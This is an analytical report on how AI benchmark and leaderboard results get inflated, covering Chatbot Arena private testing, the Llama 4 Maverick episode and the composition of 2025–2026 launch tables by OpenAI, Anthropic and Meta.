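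LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on Chatbot Arena itself. Singh and colleagues defend the choice by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard. But that correlation comes from models that weren't trained for this experiment, and it might not hold for a model that has learned from similar requests. If human voters behaved exactly like GPT-4o, the change in win rate would equal about 200 Arena points, far more than private testing could add through luck. Nobody has tested this with real votes. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on ordinary chat requests from another source, so some of the gain may come from general practice with conversation. The results are reasonable evidence that training on Arena data helps on similar tests, and the flat MMLU scores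 suggest that the benefit is narrow.

### Models that stopped appearing

The operators also decide which models keep appearing in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by March and April 2025, although LMArena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The paper calls all 205 "silently deprecated", but its percentages add up only if this total includes about 38 models that were on the official list. That leaves about 167 silent removals. Silent removals affected roughly half of the proprietary models and 87% of the open-weight and open-source ones, so the imbalance is real even though 205 is too high.

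Removing a model can distort the ranking because users' requests change over time. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is unusually good at Russian would have gained from this change if it had kept competing, but a removed model keeps a score based mostly on older requests. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task. When they shifted the battles from one kind to the other, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

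In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues limited which models could be paired, and the ranking became unreliable. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two models that were never paired only if a chain of shared opponents connects them. Both simulations describe possible effects, and Singh and colleagues did not show that removals had changed any particular rank on the real leaderboard.

According to the operators' rules, the scores remain unbiased however often each model appears, because the calculation reweights the votes. Reweighting can correct for showing some pairs of models more often than others, but not for the lack of votes on new kinds of request once a model no longer appears.

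### How the rules have changed

Singh and colleagues made five demands, and the operators have since revised their rules several times. LMArena's 2024 *Chatbot Arena Policy* was still in use, with amendments, in mid-2025. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) replaced it that September, and Arena (2026), as the company is now called, issued another version on 30 April.

| Demand | 2024 rules, with amendments to mid-2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
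|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every private variant's score | Scores go only to the developer, which can withdraw a variant | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No limit except the system's capacity | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule |
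| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | New and leading models appear more often | Models with high or uncertain scores appear more often | Typically equal chances, with more battles for new or leading models |
| List every removed model | Public list from 15 June 2025 | Public list | Public list |

Arena has fully met only the last demand. The September 2025 rules partly met the fourth by giving extra battles to models with uncertain scores, but they also favoured models with high scores. The April 2026 rules gave models roughly equal chances and dropped uncertainty as a stated criterion. Arena has not met the first three demands, including the two that deal directly with private testing. A later, undated version of the rules still sets no limit on private variants and does not require anyone to publish the variants' scores.

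The operators instead chose to label scores that private testing might have inflated. In its reply to the audit, LMArena had promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that a "preliminary" label was introduced on 18 September 2025. It applies to any model that was tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants, which is stricter than the promise. But the rules require only "enough" fresh votes to remove the label, without giving a number, and they do not require the operators to discard votes from before the release. Arena sometimes restricts a score to recent votes, as it did without explanation in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards.

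Readers can tell from the label that a score may fall, but not by how much. To estimate that, they would need to know how many variants the developer had tested, which Singh and colleagues also asked developers to disclose. Publishing this number would let readers estimate how much luck contributed to a new entry's score, and it would reveal much less about unreleased products than publishing every score. No version of the rules requires this disclosure.

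Other changes limit what developers can do. Since April 2026, a developer may list a model up to two weeks before its public release, but only after confirming in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once testing of a public model begins, the developer cannot stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. This rule does not stop developers from withdrawing disappointing scores for private variants. The rules of September 2025 and April 2026 let developers choose the system prompt for a public model, but the later undated version does not mention this option.

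The operators have dropped a commitment from their rules that would have helped outside auditors. On the amended 2024 page, they promised that from 1 July 2025 they would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the versions since September 2025, they promise only "a fraction of the data".

### Arena's customers

Researchers at several universities started Chatbot Arena in 2023. Its operators now run a company that sells evaluation services, including to AI developers whose models it ranks. When Arena changed one of its scoring methods in September 2026, it said it wanted "the community and our customers" to understand the change.

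Nothing in the audit suggests that payments have altered any scores, which depend on users' votes. But the company chooses how many variants to admit, which models to show most often and what to publish, and its customers have a stake in all three. A developer that wants feedback on an unreleased model has good reason to hide a poor result from rivals, so Arena could lose business if it published every private score.

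## A case report: the Llama 4 release

Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately before it launched Llama 4, but they could not see what Meta did with the scores. Within a week of the launch, Meta, LMArena and outside testers had published enough to establish that the version of Llama 4 Maverick with the high Arena score was not the one Meta released. There is much weaker evidence for two other allegations, that Meta trained on test data and that it used different variants for different benchmarks.

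### Second place for an experimental version

Meta released two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), begins with a list of takeaways. In one, Meta praises Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (ELO here means the Arena score). That score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the last takeaway, Meta invites readers to download Maverick "today". Meta does not say in either takeaway that the downloadable version was different from the one scored on LMArena.

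Meta acknowledged the difference in fine print, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. Its materials described the version on the leaderboard as "optimized for conversationality", which TechCrunch was the first to report. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who follows new models closely, missed the disclosure. He told The Verge that the model's second-place ranking had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. He considered the score worthless because "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

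Many users noticed that Maverick behaved differently on the leaderboard. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls the difference drastic, even when people used Meta's recommended system prompt. He also criticises Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

### The operators test the released model

LMArena responded on 8 April that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a model customised for human preference. LMArena promised to update its policies, although The Verge notes that Meta had not explicitly broken the existing rules.

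A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described this one as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". That wording makes the high score sound like a by-product of optimising for chat. Outsiders can hardly check whether it was, because Chatbot Arena's voters judge conversations, so tuning a model for conversation looks much the same as tuning it for the leaderboard.

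LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these battles the model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth under style control, an option that adjusts the ranking for answer length and formatting. Longer answers also undermine Meta's claim about cost, since they use more tokens and so cost more at the same price per token. The battles do not show how this version compared with the other variants Meta had tested.

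LMArena then added the released model to the leaderboard, and The Decoder reported that it ranked 32nd by 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been available for some time.

Voters probably did prefer the experimental version, because luck is unlikely to explain the whole fall of 30 places. The Decoder points out that models' scores often differ only marginally, so the fall may sound worse than it was. But even at 1 point per place, the gap would be 30 points, more than twice the about 13 points expected from picking the luckiest of 27 identical variants. At about 4 points per place, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments, the gap would be about 120 points.

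The Llama 4 release weakens LMArena's argument that new votes correct a lucky score, because that argument holds only if the developer releases the version that won. New votes for the experimental version would have made its score more precise, but they would not have measured how good the downloadable Maverick was.

### The allegation about test data

A rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets began with an anonymous post, which Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduced in translation. The post's writer claimed to have submitted their resignation over the practice and asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. Some of the post was hearsay, including a claim that a Meta vice-president had resigned for the same reason.

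Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, replied that the allegation was "simply not true and we would never do that". He was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in denying it. He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to online services that had not yet set the models up properly. That could explain some of the early complaints, since Epoch AI found in tests of another open-weight model that faulty providers can lower scores a great deal. It does not explain the gap on Chatbot Arena, because the two entries there were different models.

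The Arena results provide little evidence for or against this allegation, because Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorise. Independent scores on standard tests were fairly good. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the released Maverick 49 points on an index of seven tests, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for a DeepSeek model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking when it was released. Meta's benchmark claims were therefore not wildly wrong, but this does not rule out contamination, which would raise a model's scores no matter who ran the tests.

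Artificial Analysis also had to correct its own scoring. Its parser had been rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When the company began to accept them, Maverick's index rose only from 49 to 50, but Scout's rose from 36 to 43.

Outside tests contradicted Meta's claims most sharply on long documents. Meta advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens, and supported this with a test of finding a passage hidden in a long text and a measure of how well the model predicted long stretches of code. Lambert considers the first test necessary but not sufficient. Fiction.live, a website for interactive stories, tested whether models could follow a plot. With 120,000 tokens of text, Scout scored 15.6% and Maverick 28.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. The low scores suggest that Meta had reported tests on which its models did well but which were too easy to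 support its broader claim. They are not a sign that Meta trained on test data.

### What LeCun said, and how he could know

In January 2026, the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit". The more specific claim, that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, is Heikkilä's paraphrase, but Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* puts it in quotation marks as LeCun's words.

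LeCun founded FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, but a separate unit called GenAI built Llama 4. The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role* describes a post in which he said he "has not been involved in any Llama", apart from a very indirect role in the first and pushing for the open release of the second. Before a reorganisation in 2025, he reported to Meta's chief product officer, according to Fortune (2025). He was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he probably did not see the evaluations being run. The interview does not explain how he knew.

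He also had reasons to be critical, since he regards large language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence and was leaving to start a company based on a different approach. Still, a named chief scientist's account deserves more weight than an anonymous post. He told Heikkilä that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined GenAI. Manipulated results could explain this reaction, but so could the model's poor reception.

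LeCun's account may add little to what was already known. Meta had used one version of Maverick for Chatbot Arena and released another, which already fits the phrase "different models for different benchmarks". The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, says the manipulation came out almost immediately after the release. The account would be new if Meta had used other variants for tests such as mathematics or programming, but the interview identifies no such variants or tests.

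Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta "later admitted" using unreleased versions of Llama 4, each fine-tuned for specific tasks, to raise its benchmark scores. The article does not say who at Meta made the admission or when, so it does not settle the matter. Kahn may be referring to LeCun's interview, which was not a company statement. At the launch, Gabriel confirmed only the chat-optimised version on Chatbot Arena.

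### How several variants become one imaginary model

Using different variants for different benchmarks would be misleading. For example, a developer could tune one variant for chat, one for mathematics and one for programming, then report the best score on each test under a single model name.

| | Chat | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 82 | 60 | 55 | 65.7 |
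| Variant B | 64 | 78 | 60 | 67.3 |
| Variant C | 62 | 63 | 76 | 67.0 |
| Published scores | 82 | 78 | 76 | 78.7 |
| Rival model | 74 | 72 | 71 | 72.3 |

The published scores are higher than the rival's on all three tests. But any single variant a customer downloads scores lower than the rival on two of the three, and even the best variant's average is 5 points lower.

This problem differs from the winner's curse because it doesn't involve luck. Each score could be exactly right, and rerunning the same variants on fresh questions would confirm it. To find the error, someone has to run one variant on every test. LMArena in effect did this when it added the released Maverick to a leaderboard where Meta had entered a different version.

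The size of the distortion depends on how many variants and benchmarks there are. Suppose a developer has *N* variants whose true scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation *t*, and a variant's strength on one benchmark says nothing about its strength on another. Taking the best variant separately on each of *K* benchmarks gives an average that exceeds the average of the best single variant by about

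*t* · *e*(*N*) · (1 − 1/√*K*)

where *e*(*N*) is the expected maximum from the winner's curse formula. With ten variants, nine benchmarks and a standard deviation of 3 points, the excess is about 3.1 points. It is smaller if the same variant tends to be best at everything, and larger if tuning for one test harms performance on others, as in the table.

Reporting several variants is fair if the developer names the variant behind each score. A developer can also fairly report a single set of scores for a product that routes each request to the most suitable variant, if it tests the whole product, including routing errors. Meta's announcement partly met the first condition because it attributed the Arena score to an experimental chat version. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of documents about the models, treats that score as a marketing claim and advises readers to interpret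 it separately from the benchmark tables in Meta's model card.

### How much one case can establish

The Llama 4 episode shows that a large developer promoted a new model with the score of a version it did not release. It does not show how common this practice is, because nobody has checked a representative sample of launches in the same way.

The way the episode came to light also makes it a poor guide to how common the practice is. Meta had mentioned an experimental version in its announcement, and users could download the released version and compare how the two behaved. LMArena could then test the released version and was willing to publish battles from the experimental one. A developer that described its entry less openly, or offered its model only through its own service, would be harder to catch. Llama 4 also disappointed many users, which gave them more reason to look for an explanation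 than if they had liked it. The Decoder writes that other developers probably optimise for the leaderboard in similar ways, but it gives no examples.

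## Case reports: how launch tables are composed

Llama 4 drew attention because one of its scores came from a version that nobody could download. Developers make less conspicuous choices in almost every table of results they publish with a new model. For a few launches, enough information is public to work out how one of these choices affected the comparison.

### Number of attempts

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0% on the knowledge test MMLU, next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. It also claimed that Gemini was the first model to outperform human experts, whose estimated score is 89.8%. But the two models were tested differently. GPT-4 was shown five example questions with answers and then answered each test question once. Gemini generated 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, Google used the majority answer, and otherwise it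 used Gemini's single most likely answer.

Google's technical report on Gemini gives both models' scores under both methods.

| | 32 samples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 | 87.3% | 86.4% |

Gemini leads GPT-4 by 2.7 points when both models use 32 samples and trails by 2.7 under the other method. Mixing the methods added only 0.9 points to Gemini's lead. Using 32 samples mattered far more, raising Gemini's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9. Google would have come first even with the same method for both models, as long as it could choose the method.

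In February 2025 xAI introduced Grok 3 with a bar chart of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics test. The bars for both Grok 3 reasoning models were taller than the bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. A lighter extension on each Grok bar showed the model's score when it attempted each problem 64 times and its most common answer was counted. The o3-mini-high bar had no extension, and both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high on first attempts alone. A report carried by Business Ghana that April noted that critics had accused xAI of publishing misleading charts. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's models only with each other.

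Voting over 64 attempts can change a score substantially. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a problem correctly, the right answer wins a majority of 64 attempts about 93% of the time, even if all the wrong attempts agree with each other. Voting lowers the score on problems where the model usually makes the same mistake. A model gains the most when it is right slightly more often than not on many problems, so nobody can convert between single-attempt and voted scores without the individual answers.

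### Which questions count

In a milder case, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with a SWE-bench Verified score of 54.6%, which left out 23 problems that its infrastructure could not run. OpenAI added that the score would be 52.1% if those problems counted as failures.

OpenAI omitted the problems for a reason that did not depend on GPT-4.1's performance, but they could still be harder or easier than average. A difference of 2.5 points is also large enough to reverse the order of two close competitors if one developer reports on 477 problems and the other on all 500.

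Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, reports several results on only part of a benchmark. On ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs, Anthropic dropped 34 of 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the hidden checks. On a legal test, it dropped 16 of 1,251 tasks for faulty data and says it identified them before testing. On BenchCAD, which asks for code that draws mechanical parts, it used a random 1,000 of 17,900 files. Outsiders can check the ProgramBench exclusions by running the original programs, but they have to rely on Anthropic's statement about when it identified the 16 legal tasks.

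### Version and computing budget

OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. Other models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

The gap is too large to be luck, but at least four other things could explain it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or more computation, and noted that the two tests covered different sets of problems (180 in one version of FrontierMath and 290 in a later one). The released o3 was also a different model from the one in the demonstration and had been tuned for use in products. OpenAI had described its December settings as aggressive, and its chart included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's later result, but people remembered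 "over 25%".

OpenAI had also paid for the development of FrontierMath. Fortune reports that the company apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until the day OpenAI presented o3. Readers of the December announcement were relying on OpenAI's own run of a test whose funding had been secret until that day. The funding doesn't explain the difference between the two scores.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

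ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games. An AI system has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, keeps some of the games private.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September 2026, claims that the new model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day, confirms that figure but also gives a much lower one. ARC Prize ran the model on the hidden games in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

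| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes the record of a long game, a feature called compaction. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

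OpenAI had argued for the second approach five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI argues that its own products use these settings, so a test without them underrates what customers get. Any developer can use them through OpenAI's public interface.

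ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games with this interface. It accepts that a model's performance with its developer's own features is a separate and reasonable question, and it now plans to publish both results for new models.

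Either harness is defensible, and OpenAI's is easier to justify if the aim is to bring out a model's best performance. But the launch table mixes the two, listing Astra's 99.9% from OpenAI's harness beside Standard harness scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra leads Opus 5 by 69.7 points in that row, but by 32.5 points when both models use the Standard harness. OpenAI had argued in July that Sol's 7.8% was a poor guide to its ability. If the two settings tripled Sol's score on the hidden games as they had on the public ones, it would be a little over 20%. Astra would still be far ahead, so its improvement is real, but the mismatch exaggerates it.

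OpenAI's announcement also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That result, too, comes from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's own post calls Astra a major milestone but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

The choice of 99.9% over the other adapter scores is a small example of selection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the highest of the six adapter scores. OpenAI notes under its launch tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it probably applied its usual rule. The six scores average 98.3%, so reporting the best one gains 1.6 points over the average. The same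 rule would add more on noisier tests because of the winner's curse.

### Partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI agent can carry out 108 long tasks on a computer desktop. Each task has several weighted checkpoints. Anthropic reports both a partial score, which is the average share of credit a model earns, and a strict score, which is the share of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint.

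| Model | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |

The three models rank in the same order under strict and partial scoring, with similar gaps. The choice of metric has more effect on what a customer expects. A partial score of 75% could come from a model that passes three of four equal checkpoints on every task and finishes none, or from one that completes three quarters of the tasks and passes no checkpoints on the rest. Partial credit helps researchers measure progress on tasks that no model can finish yet, but an employer who needs a completed form will care more about the strict score.

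OpenAI's launch table lists 72.6% for Astra, 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, but leaves the cell for Fable 5.1 empty. Anthropic's 77.9% for Fable 5.1 is not comparable with these scores because the configurations differ. OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work without the internet, and took the Claude score from the benchmark's official leaderboard. Anthropic used the full set, with further corrections to the tasks and grading scripts. Opus 5 scored 5.2 points higher in Anthropic's version. If Fable 5.1 benefited equally, it would score about 72.7% in OpenAI's version, practically level with Astra. Two developers can therefore each publish a leading score on the same benchmark when their models are about equally good.

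Anthropic does not consistently use the stricter metric either. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, it reports the share of grading criteria that its models met instead of the share of tasks on which they met all the criteria. These metrics can differ widely. On the legal test, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but met all of them on only 19.1% of tasks. Anthropic reports both figures for that test and gives the lower one first.

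### Three launches in three days

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, the day after Fable 5.1 came out and the day before OpenAI announced Astra. This close timing makes it easier to compare how different companies filled their launch tables. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tables differ greatly in length.

| | GPT-6 Astra, launch tables | Claude Fable 5.1, summary table |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 40 | 14 |
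| Models from other developers | 4 | 1 |
| Rows with a score for at least one of them | 27 | 8 |
| Of those, rows where one of them beats the new model | 5 | 1 |
| Rows where the new model beats its predecessor | 38 of 38 | 12 of 14 |

None of the three companies compared its model with all the leading ones. OpenAI compared Astra with three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic compared its model with only one from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, although some later parts of its system card include Gemini models. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's claims, says Meta compared Muse Spark with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

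Eight tests appear in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tables, and six more of OpenAI's rows appear in the body of Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's table has six rows that OpenAI's lacks, including three variants of the programming test SWE-bench. At least nine of OpenAI's rows come from its internal tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

OpenAI's table leaves more than half the cells for the four outside models empty, with 71 scores out of a possible 160. Gemini has 8, Fable 5.1 has 17, and Opus 5 and the older Fable 5 have 23 each. In 13 of the 40 rows, the table compares Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol or with no other model. A footnote gives a fair reason for some of the gaps, which is that both Fable models refuse most of the questions on three biology and chemistry tests. It doesn't explain why Opus 5 and Gemini have no scores on those tests.

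OpenAI's table has no Muse Spark or Grok models. It does include Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out the same day as Muse Spark 1.3, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), so timing does little to justify leaving out Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) scores both Grok 4.6 and the available version of Muse Spark 1.3 at 61 on its general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and above Gemini 3.8 Flash at 58.7, so both omitted models were serious competitors. Meta had a better reason to leave out Fable 5.1, which was one day old.

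DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 programming tasks, is the only test known to appear in all three launches, and it shows how omitting a rival can change the ranking. In OpenAI's row, Astra leads with 74.1%, followed by Gemini with 73.8% and Opus 5 with 73.7%. Meta claims 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, so including Meta's figure would have put Astra second. None of these differences means much, because the standard error of a single score on 113 tasks is about 4 points.

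Fable 5.1 comes last of the six models in that row, with 67.4%. Anthropic left DeepSWE out of its summary table. The body of the system card gives the same score, without scores for any other model, and argues that the test's hidden checks reject some valid solutions. That may be true, since Anthropic says it found such cases by reading the failed attempts, but forking paths are a risk if the low score prompted the reading. Anthropic also left out tests on which Fable 5.1 did very well, such as FrontierSWE v2, a test of long programming tasks on which it came first, so the summary table does not simply list its wins.

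### Gains over the previous model

In OpenAI's table, Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol in all 38 rows that have a score for both. A much better model might do that even if the rows were chosen honestly, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes independent tests by Artificial Analysis that found Astra worse than Sol on economically valuable tasks, banking support, scientific programming in Python and long-context reasoning. The table has no separate row for any of these declines.

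OpenAI may have left them out because of the scores, or it may have chosen tests of the skills it had been working on, which would produce the same pattern. It did report Artificial Analysis's overall index, on which Astra improved only from 60.9 to 61.2 and trailed all three Claude models.

Anthropic's launch table includes two tests on which Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. The biggest relative jump in the table, according to Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, is on AutomationBench, where the score rose from 17.1% to 31.4%. Some of that gain may come from a change in how Anthropic handled tasks blocked by its safety filters. When the filters stopped Fable 5 from answering, it scored zero on the task, whereas another Claude model could take over for Fable 5.1.

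How an evaluator scores blocked tasks can change a result by several points. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports an independent run of the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which other Claude models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% with that help and 79.0% when Vals AI counted all 23 as failures. The higher score reflects what a customer with the same backup arrangement would experience, and the lower score is closer to what Fable 5.1 can do alone with its filters on.

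### Scores that customers could not get

All three companies reported scores from configurations that ordinary customers could not use. OpenAI ran Astra's main cybersecurity tests without the safeguards of the public version, which refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's summary has a single column for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Only approved organisations can use Mythos. Meta's highest scores come from a "max" setting that it had so far offered only to partners. On Artificial Analysis's index, that setting scores 62, only one point higher than the best setting available to ordinary customers.

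Turning safeguards off is right for testing dangerous capabilities, but a buyer comparing products needs the score with safeguards on. Anthropic reports both scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 56% for Fable 5.1 and 61% for Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI used Fable's 55.8% in that row, which puts Astra first with 57.9%. If it had used the Mythos score, Astra would have been second. OpenAI did use Mythos scores in the Fable columns for ExploitGym, a hacking test, and ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how well a model locates items on a screen. Each decision makes sense by itself. On ExploitGym, a filtered model's refusals would have made Astra's lead look larger than it was, so using the Mythos score helped the rival.

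### Whose numbers for the rivals

Anthropic says its summary table uses competitors' own published results or benchmark leaderboards. OpenAI took Claude's BenchCAD scores from Anthropic and the OSWorld score from the official leaderboard, and did its own run of Claude on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations.

This could disadvantage rivals, much as a lack of tuning disadvantages baselines in academic papers. The two companies' figures for the same models give only limited support to that suspicion.

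| Test and model | In OpenAI's table | In Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5 | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 | 44.5% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5 | 21.4% | 24.7% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 19.6% |
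| ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 96.5% |

On several rows, a company's model scores higher in its rival's table than in its own. OpenAI gives Fable 5 a higher score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than Anthropic does, and Anthropic gives GPT-5.6 Sol a higher score on AutomationBench than OpenAI does. On HealthBench, however, all three Claude models score 2.4 to 4.0 points lower in OpenAI's runs than in Anthropic's. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, and Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8. A grader might favour answers in the style of its own model family, but the comparison can't establish that, because the runs may have differed in other ways too.

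Astra's 63.4% is 2.5 points above Fable 5's score in OpenAI's table but only 0.1 points above the score Anthropic reported for Fable 5. Comparing across the two sources would put Astra at a disadvantage, because it was not scored with Anthropic's more favorable grader. To find out which model is better at medicine, one outside party would need to test both.

Meta also seems to have tested a rival's model itself. According to Tenten, a secondary source, Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Meta's internal framework. Such a result is not equivalent to an entry on the benchmark's verified leaderboard. Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile moved to version 4.0 of the benchmark, so their version 4.0 scores cannot be compared with Meta's.

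### Scores that changed after publication

Launch tables are not always final. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five metrics that changed within hours.

| Score | First copy, 3 September | Later that afternoon | In later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal hallucination test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
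| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench tasks | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

OpenAI also raised Astra's score on a coding test from 57.7% to 57.9%, and two Claude scores on HealthBench Professional by 1.5 and 1.9 points. The company told Forlini that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise and that it had made corrections so the numbers would be its best estimates.

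Not all the changes favour Astra. Doubling Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and the higher Claude scores narrowed Astra's lead in medicine. Several of the most flattering changes later disappeared. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores rise. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, replied that configurations normally keep changing in the final days before a launch. The archived copies are consistent with either explanation, because they show which scores OpenAI published but not how many runs it could choose from.

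They do show that OpenAI had more than one defensible score for the same model on the same test. Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% on FrontierMath is large, but the published percentages fit a set of only 41 scored problems, on which the drop would be four problems.

### Is a footnote enough?

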